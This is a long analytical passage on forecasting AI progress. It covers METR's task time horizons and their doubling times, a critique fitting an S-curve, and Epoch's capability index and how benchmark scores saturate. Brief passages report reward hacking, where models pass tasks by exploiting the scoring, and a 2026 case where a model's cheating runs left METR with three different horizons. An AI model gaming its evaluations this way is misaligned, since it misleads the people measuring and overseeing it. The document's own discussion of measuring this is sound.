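Julian Schrittwieser's essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (27 September 2025) is the best-known application of these ideas to AI. Schrittwieser works at Anthropic and earlier helped build the game-playing systems AlphaGo and MuZero at DeepMind. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* describes the essay as a reply to claims that AI progress had stalled and that the industry was in a bubble.

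Schrittwieser compares those claims to the first weeks of the pandemic, when politicians and journalists kept treating it as a remote threat even though anyone who extended the trend could see its timing and scale. He thinks commentators on AI are repeating the mistake. Some see that a model can write programs but still makes errors, and conclude that it will never do the work as well as a person. Others talk to two successive models, notice little difference in ordinary conversation, and decide that progress has stopped.

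He contrasts this with two measurements, METR's time horizon and OpenAI's GDPval. In GDPval, experienced professionals compare AI work with human work on tasks from 44 occupations. He extended the trends to predict that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026, and that at least one would match human experts across many industries before the end of that year. If Mollick's description of sixteen-hour prompts is right, the first prediction came true on time.

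The essay's strongest point is that people confuse how capable AI is with how fast it is improving. A list of errors that today's models make describes their current ability, and a system could make all of them while improving very quickly. The pandemic comparison is weaker. Epidemiologists had reason to expect exponential growth because each infected person infects several others until immunity or changed behaviour slows the spread. AI has no such simple mechanism, so Schrittwieser's forecast depends on whether the benchmark trends are sound and will last.

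### Where the argument stops

Wagenaar and Sagaria could mark guesses as too low because they had generated their series from a formula. Their answer of 22,000 is correct only if the index follows that formula for five more years. A participant who doubted that pollution could rise 150-fold in five years would have had a sensible reason to give a low number, but would still have counted as biased. Nobody knows the formula for AI progress, so a low forecast could come from the same bias or from a belief that growth will slow.

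People sometimes blame exponential growth bias for forecasts that don't rest on intuition. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* attributes repeated underestimates of AI progress to "exponential blindness". Its example is a preprint in which University of Pennsylvania researchers argued that METR's trend was an S-curve about to level off. The preprint appeared on the day that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models. The researchers may have been wrong, but they fitted an explicit curve to data rather than guessing by intuition how the trend would continue, so the way to answer them is to examine the fit.

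The pandemic also shows how a correction can mislead. In March 2020, Lammers and colleagues told participants that cases kept doubling every three days. Someone who applied that rate to the death count of 39,014 on 18 April would have predicted about 197,000 a week later, more than three times the real number, because deaths were by then taking about two weeks to double. The comparison is rough, since deaths lag behind cases.

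People who know about exponential growth bias could make this error with AI by treating every forecast of a slowdown as a failure of intuition, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Romano's logarithmic group guessed too high, but may have misread the chart. Schonger and Sele found that people who are aware of the bias still underestimate. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) found that participants had a poor understanding of why they made errors, since the amount they would pay for help with the arithmetic was only weakly related to how much it helped them.

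As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have shown people charts of AI progress and asked them to continue the trend. The claim that commentators underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias is therefore inferred from studies of pollution figures, savings and an epidemic. Researchers could test it by showing people METR results up to an earlier date, on both linear and logarithmic scales, and comparing their guesses with the results of later models.

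## The length of tasks AI can complete, and the curves fitted to it

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 as a measure that, unlike a percentage score, has no upper limit. METR reduces each AI model's results on a few hundred computing tasks to a single task length, and how it does this determines how much its chart can show.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and automatic scoring.

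METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

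Each AI model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, with software that lets it run commands and use tools. Every run counts as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model passes by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

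This is the logistic formula again, with the logarithm of task length in place of calendar time. METR fits h and β separately to each AI model's passes and failures. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR does not use release dates to calculate the horizons. It uses them only afterwards, to plot the horizons and fit a trend line, so the calculation does not build in exponential growth.

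### What the slope means for Claude Opus 4.5

METR's first published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, were 289 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. The second is 0.093 times the first, and solving (1/4)^(1/β) = 0.093 gives a slope, β, of about 0.585. With that slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

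| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% |
| 10 hours | 39% |
| 52 hours | 20% |

The success rate falls gradually, dropping from 80% to 20% only when tasks become about 115 times as long, so the model can still complete some tasks longer than its 50% horizon. If the slope were 1, the same 50% horizon would correspond to an 80% horizon of 72 minutes, and the model would be much more reliable on short tasks.

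The slope is also the less certain of the two numbers, because a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. METR (2026) showed this by refitting the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 but almost doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours. METR also found that the curves predicted results on unseen tasks best when all AI models shared one slope. Apparent differences in reliability between two models with similar 50% horizons may therefore be partly noise.

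### The series and its doubling times

The table gives METR's 50% horizons for some of the leading models since GPT-4. The first five values come from January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The last comes from March 2026, after METR corrected its calculation.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
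| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled between seven and eight times in just under three years, or about once every four and a half months. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for which it gives only a lower bound of 16 hours. METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

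The doubling time depends heavily on where the analyst starts counting.

| Models counted | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Yearly growth, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest the oldest models on the enlarged suite, so the figure for 2019 onwards combines old and new measurements. The later start dates give faster growth, as they would if progress had sped up. But only 11 of the models tested on the enlarged suite set a record when they came out, so the fastest figure is based on very few data points.

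The columns also differ, although the AI models behind them are mostly the same. When METR changed the tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. That steepened the line and cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. A change of tasks can therefore shift the trend by this much even if AI progress has not sped up.

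The March 2026 correction was smaller. METR's software had included a penalty that favoured shallow slopes, which raised the 50% horizon for the strongest models and generally lowered the 80% horizon. After METR removed the penalty on 3 March, 50% values for recent models fell by up to 20%. A 20% fall is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the fastest rate in the table. Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320 with the new tasks, then fell to about 4.9 hours (294 minutes) after the correction, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its values from METR's data file in October 2026.

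### From a doubling time to a date

METR predicted in its original paper that within five years AI systems would automate many software tasks that take people a month. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, so reaching a month would take 3.8 doublings (log₂(167/12)).

At 89 days per doubling, that takes about 11 months, to January 2027. At 131 days it takes 16 months, to June 2027, and at 196 days about two years, to February 2028. All three dates come from extending a straight line on the same logarithmic chart, and they differ only in which earlier models the line is fitted to.

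Errors in the starting level matter less. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were six hours, the forecast would include one more doubling, and the predicted date would be three months later at the fastest rate and six and a half months later at the slowest.

The required success rate matters more. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only a little over an hour, so reaching month-long tasks at that success rate would take about seven doublings. That is around 21 months at the fastest rate and nearly four years at the slowest. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so no forecast of this kind can draw on results from month-long tasks.

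### A sigmoid fitted to the same models

In a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, University of Pennsylvania researchers Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's trend is an S-curve. The February 2026 version of *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fits an S-curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR had marked as leading in their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes per month stops rising and starts to fall, is 6 June 2025.

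A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so an inflection in June 2025 implies a ceiling. On METR's first suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes in August. If the curve was between those two values in June, it will level off between about 3 and 4.5 hours.

Ge and colleagues fitted the curve by minimising squared errors in minutes, whereas METR minimises errors in the logarithm. By their measure, missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 10% adds far more error than missing GPT-2 by a factor of a thousand, because GPT-2's horizon was so short. The last few models therefore determine the curve's shape. An S-curve with this inflection that passes near the values for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max must double about every 75 days early on. Extended back to 2019, it would give GPT-2 a horizon of millionths of a second.

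The same choice explains much of the S-curve's apparent advantage. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had not fitted its line to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They describe continued exponential growth as plausible and present their own curve as a competing hypothesis.

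#### Base models and reasoning

Their more interesting proposal is a reason growth might slow. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step, each following its own S-curve. In their fit, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. On this account, reasoning arrived as base models were levelling off and masked their slowdown, so growth would continue only if another breakthrough of the same size followed.

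They also prove a result about the product of evenly spaced S-curves, each representing a technology. While all the technologies are young, their growth rates add up. As each one matures, it stops contributing to growth, and the product levels off after the last inflection. The growth rate can only fall in this simplified case, whereas METR's measurements show it rising since 2024. In the version they fitted to the data, growth can speed up for a while because reasoning starts as a small addition to the base model and becomes a large multiplier.

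#### What later models did

The single S-curve failed quickly. In December 2025, METR had already published a horizon of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the same suite, slightly above the implied ceiling. Ge and colleagues did not include that model. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on their preprint, METR added Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon is 12 hours. The larger suite accounts for some of the gap, but even if it raised the ceiling by 55%, as it raised GPT-5's value, the ceiling would be only about seven hours. Mythos Preview later had an even longer horizon. A plateau at a few hours no longer fits these estimates, although each has a wide margin of error and the errors are related because the models attempt the same tasks.

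The two-part curve is harder to test. Ge and colleagues expected it to stay close to METR's seven-month exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten. Progress in early 2026 was faster than either curve predicted. Doubling GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes over seven months gives just under six hours in June 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already reached twice that in February. The predicted flattening begins just after METR's suite stops giving reliable values, so a flat line on the chart could simply mean that the suite is saturated.

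In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that an eventual limit is no reason to expect a slowdown now. This is a good answer to the single S-curve, whose ceiling came entirely from its fit to a few recent points. METR itself fits no S-curve, because early data leave the ceiling so uncertain. The argument about reasoning needs a different reply, because it rests on a proposed cause for a slowdown. Someone who rejects it has to explain why training in reasoning will keep improving, or what will take over from it.

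### A statistical reanalysis of the chart

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability together. They let the relation between difficulty and the time a task takes humans follow a flexible curve instead of a straight line.

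The relation between task length and difficulty was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for these systems than one that takes 3 minutes. A slight improvement can therefore raise an AI model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. The next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to five hours, requires a much larger improvement, although both increases have the same height on METR's chart.

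Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the flexible curve was just following noise. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. On all 12 measures they tried, both of their statistical models had better average scores than the version of METR's method they used for comparison. The gains came mainly from models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals, but the estimates for the strongest models hardly changed.

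Nguyen and Fithian state that they do not dispute the exponential growth in the chart. They also found that their estimates of each model's general ability, once rescaled, matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's line may therefore be a good record of ability at software tasks even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Extending the line to month-long tasks also assumes that difficulty will keep rising with the time a task takes humans, which the data do not guarantee beyond 30 hours.

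### Too few long tasks, and uncertain human times

In a January 2026 note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's original paper, wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. The biggest problem is with the longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described the enlarged task suite as nearly saturated.

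The suite has so few long tasks that a handful can change a model's horizon by hours when that horizon is near the edge of the suite's range. METR keeps most of its tasks secret so that developers cannot train on them. When it left out the public tasks in its March analysis, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model had done especially well on four public tasks in machine-learning research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found the scores legitimate.

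Estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are the most likely to be overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One rough method gives a correction of about 30%, but METR cannot rule out anything between zero and 60%.

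These errors affect the estimated horizons much more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in human times included. Counting the attempts at which people failed raised horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every task were really half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same.

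An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler points out that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make long tasks seem to take less time than an ordinary professional would need. METR had not published the data needed to test this.

### Tidy tasks

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the graph more broadly, calling the tasks contrived and the people METR timed a small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR accepts much of the criticism of its tasks. It designs them so that a newcomer can start without background knowledge, so a two-hour task resembles two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer, not by someone who knows the project. It also chooses tasks that a computer can score, and in its follow-up work AI models did substantially worse when people judged the results as a whole.

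The difference can be large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 46% of the time on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Naam's objection to the chart is based on such figures, and it applies to anyone who reads 12 hours as the length of an ordinary assignment. It affects the growth rate only if AI improves at different speeds on tidy and messy work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels, but most of its evidence comes from software.

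### The 50% bar and the scoring of cheats

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, objects that success half the time is too low a bar. He is plainly right for many uses. On the curve for Opus 4.5, a 99% success rate corresponds to tasks of only about seven seconds. That number is unreliable because the curve fits poorly for easy tasks. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

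Requiring 80% success instead of 50% lowers every point on the chart but need not change the trend. If the slope β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same rate. METR reports that the two trends have been very similar.

At its 50% horizon, a model tends to succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across the whole data set, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A user who learns which tasks a model does reliably can therefore get more from it than its average success rate suggests.

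A higher bar would not solve the problem of cheating. In June 2026 METR obtained three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated, and did not consider the figures robust. Counting such a run as a failure may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly, counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, and leaving it out changes the set of tasks. These choices affect the horizon more as fewer tasks remain at the top of the suite.

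### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR released new evaluations on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models and abilities relevant to AI research, and concludes that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, which counts against a general plateau since the summer.

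Results were much weaker where success depended on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links the gap to reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for work such as choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. The length of checkable tasks that AI can complete could therefore keep doubling every few months while AI improves much more slowly at deciding which tasks are worth doing.

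## Capability indices and tests for a change of pace

METR's chart rests on one set of tasks, which are nearly too easy to measure the strongest models. A capability index can stay useful longer than any single test because researchers can add harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate. Epoch's index, the ECI, combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch launched it in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, hoping that long-run trends would reveal changes in the pace of progress.

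### How the index combines different tests

A plain average of benchmark scores would not work, because few models have taken the same tests. Researchers seldom run a new model on tests that its predecessors had mastered, or an old model on tests written years later. Epoch instead uses item-response theory, the method from educational testing that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's data. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has an ability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

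score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's ability, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

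A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the observed scores. Suppose models A and B have taken one benchmark, and models B and C another. B's two results help show how much harder one benchmark is than the other, so Epoch can compare A with C although they share no test. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% reveal little about ability. The calculation does not use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

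The formula does not fix the scale, since adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave its predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference in ability between these two models, which were released about 14 months apart.

### What a point means

Each additional point on the index multiplies a model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e^α, which raises the odds by 23% on ARC-AGI and 8% on WeirdML. A gain of 14 points, roughly a year's progress at the recent pace, multiplies the odds by 19 on ARC-AGI and by three on WeirdML.

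Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test. In theory, a gain of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The forum post *General capability* disputes this, because modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, and going from an IQ of 85 to 100 is not really the same increment as going from 115 to 130. The objection weakens any claim that progress has been exactly steady, since a different formula could stretch the top of the scale. It matters less for claims of an abrupt change of slope, because smoothly stretching the scale would not remove one.

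Another problem is that the index treats ability as a single quantity. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ability with four, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty suits both. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which Epoch acknowledges can make the index overestimate some models. If companies shifted their training towards the kinds of tasks in the index, it would rise faster even if progress in other abilities did not speed up.

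Measurement error is large compared with a few months of progress. In Epoch's September 2026 data, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is almost half a year of progress at the recent pace. In November, Epoch changed its statistical method to get better-justified uncertainty estimates (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) report that the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

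### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record. Epoch fitted two connected straight lines to the records, and the fit was best when the lines met at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

The date is much less certain than the change itself. When Epoch repeated the fit on random resamples of the data, the 90% range for the speedup was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. All of those dates are before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

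The method may explain the early date. Because the two lines have to meet, a sudden jump in September would require the steeper line to start months earlier to reach the new level. The data may also have contributed, since they list a score of 132 for Gemini 1.5 Pro under May 2024, whereas Epoch's later table gives 127 for the May version and 133 for the September version.

In its April 2026 study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI applied a stricter test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure.

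| Curve | What happens to the growth rate |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Stays constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Differs between the two groups, with a possible jump in level |
| Straight line with at most one break | Changes once, if the data support a break |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount every year |
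| Power law | Rises at a pace set by a fitted exponent |
| Exponential | The accelerating part grows by the same factor every year |
| Hyperbolic | Rises without limit towards a finite date |

Epoch judged each curve by how well it predicted models it had not been fitted to. For the ECI, Epoch first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured the errors on later models, then added one more model and repeated this. It chose in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the following six months. This is a harder test than the one Ge and colleagues applied to their S-curve.

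Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and across them the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The conclusion held under four ways of selecting the data, including one that prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

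WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Models taking the test get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. It also can't isolate the cause, because in the same few months companies gave models more computing power per answer, used more reinforcement learning and trained models to write out their reasoning. The test on later data can't fully guard against hindsight, because analysts chose to separate reasoning models from the rest after seeing that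 reasoning models did well.

In a follow-up with data to September 2026, Epoch AI puts the pace at 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models and six for other models. The lower figure is partly due to the trend line starting with GPT-4, an exceptional model that makes the line look flat. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since, and Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points. The earlier analysis avoids this problem by starting in 2021, and gives a speedup of about 1.9 times instead of 2.3.

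### Whether 2026 shows a second step

The April study left open whether the pace had stepped up once or was still rising, because several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the separate lines. The next record scores fit a single step better. The table gives the average pace between pairs of record-setting models, calculated from Epoch's scores.

| Models | Period | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
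| o1-mini to GPT-5 | September 2024 to August 2025 | 15 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | August 2025 to June 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | August 2025 to September 2026 | 18 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | August 2025 to November 2026 | 19 |

Until June 2026, the public record score was rising no faster than it had in the first year of reasoning models. It then stalled, and no model in Epoch's table, which runs to mid-August, beat Fable 5's 162.5, although the trend had reached 164.5 by then. Astra scored 169, and Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174.

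The earlier trend predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of that range. A one-point revision could put it inside or outside the range, and Epoch fitted the trend before changing its method. A score of 174 is consistent with either a doubling of the pace since June or one unusually strong model on the old trend. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI may be speeding up its own development, but add that this score is "just one data point".

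The public data do not yet establish a second step, though the last two record scores make it more plausible than it seemed in the summer. On the old trend, scores would not reach 174 until about April 2027. If new models keep beating that score by several points before then, that will be strong evidence of a lasting change of pace.

A second index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, is less helpful than it seems because its scores before and after September aren't directly comparable. Artificial Analysis changed the index that month, and its announcement of version 4.3 put the best models of that week at 53. Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, and Fable 5.2 leads the index with 65 in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. These similar scores therefore don't show that progress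 has stopped.

Users may not notice a gain of this size either. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz finds that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. If both models already do a task well nearly every time, users will see little difference between them on that task.

#### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

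People had already argued about a second step in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. The model scored roughly eight points above Claude Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's internal version of the index. Opus 4.6 was only two months older, and a gain of that size had previously taken about half a year. Naam converted the score to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive result, though he relied on an AI model for the conversion.

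Public scores for related models suggest a jump within Anthropic's series and a much smaller one for the industry. Opus 4.6 scored 155 in February and Opus 4.7 scored 156 in April, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 that same month. Fable 5, which has the same base model as Claude Mythos 5, beat OpenAI's score by less than a point in June. If Mythos Preview had been as capable as Fable 5 in April, it would have been three points above the trend, or two to three months ahead, which is well within the normal scatter.

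### Why steady progress looks like a leap on one benchmark

Mythos Preview seemed to be a jump partly because of the series that people compared it with. Single benchmarks can create the same impression even when every model is on trend. Rearranging Epoch's formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D)

where p is the score. The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success. If ability rises at a constant rate, so do the log-odds, but the percentage follows an S-curve.

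Raising a benchmark score from 10% to 90% always takes a gain of 4.4 in log-odds, from −2.2 to 2.2. That gain corresponds to 21 index points on ARC-AGI, or 18 months at 14 points a year, and to 55 points on WeirdML, or nearly four years. At the same pace, a series of models that started at 1% on ARC-AGI would score 16% after one year, 78% after two and 99% after three. Scores would rise slowly, jump by 62 percentage points and then level off, even though ability grew by the same amount each year.

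How sudden the leap looks depends on how much a test's questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test with questions of similar difficulty detects small differences in ability, but only within a narrow range. Including questions of very different difficulty widens that range but makes the measurement noisier.

The same gain in percentage points can also represent different amounts of progress, depending on the starting score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) highlights a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. A rise from 5% to 35% is a gain of 2.3 in log-odds, nearly twice the gain from 35% to 65%.

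#### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored the best model at 0.5% at the March 2026 launch and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation scored Astra at 62.7% in September. Measured in log-odds, the best score rose by 4.5 in the first four months and 1.4 in the next six weeks, or roughly one a month in both periods. The same gains look like a sharp acceleration when measured in percentage points, at 30 in the first period and 33 in the much shorter second one.

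The total gain was still large. From Opus 4.6, the leader at launch, to Astra, log-odds rose by 5.8 while the index rose by about 14 points, which would make ARC-AGI-3 about twice as steep as ARC-AGI. The benchmark alone can't show whether the test is steep or developers improved at it faster than they did in general.

The score of 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), which is the right harness for comparing models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness that uses features designed by OpenAI. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* argues that both figures are legitimate only if people report the configuration with them. A chart that switched from the standard harness to the other one would make a change of software look like progress in the model.

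#### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of advanced mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% early in 2026, GPT-5.5 about 75%, and Fable 5 88% in June. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra reached 97.6% in September and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

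After the jump to 75%, progress seems to slow when measured in percentage points, with gains of 13 and then about 10. In log-odds, the last gain is about twice the one before it. But the set has only 43 problems and Astra missed just one, so a single problem has a large effect on the last gain in log-odds.

#### The argument that progress is not exponential

*Large language models are not improving exponentially* replies to Mollick, who had fitted exponential curves to four benchmarks scored in percentages. The curve for GDPval doubled every 237 days and would have passed the maximum of 100% in April 2026. The curve for GPQA Diamond, a science test, overestimated the score of each of the latest eight models. The essay concludes that the scores follow S-curves and are evidence that AI's improvement is slowing.

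The criticism of the curves is right, since a percentage can't grow exponentially for long. But it doesn't support the conclusion about AI, because scores on a saturated test level off however fast ability is growing. The pace did not fall on an index that includes harder tests. By Naam's rule of thumb, the steady rise of that index means exponential growth in task length.

The essay's point about cost is harder to answer. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, one of Mollick's benchmarks, GPT-5.4 led at $8.08 per attempt, while GPT-5.1, released four months earlier, had cost $0.28 at a lower setting. Some of the improvement came from spending more on each answer. The ECI doesn't adjust for cost either, so part of its rise may also come from higher spending and could slow if customers stop paying for longer reasoning. But higher spending doesn't obviously explain the latest record. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth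 less per token (a word or piece of a word) than Fable 5 did in June, although it may use more tokens on each task.

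## Measurements made inside the AI companies

Public scores up to November 2026 do not show whether AI progress has sped up a second time since reasoning models arrived. The AI companies have better evidence, because they can test models that outsiders never see and they know how much computing power, staff time and AI help went into each one. In 2026 Anthropic let METR study such evidence, and OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI succeeds at their own research.

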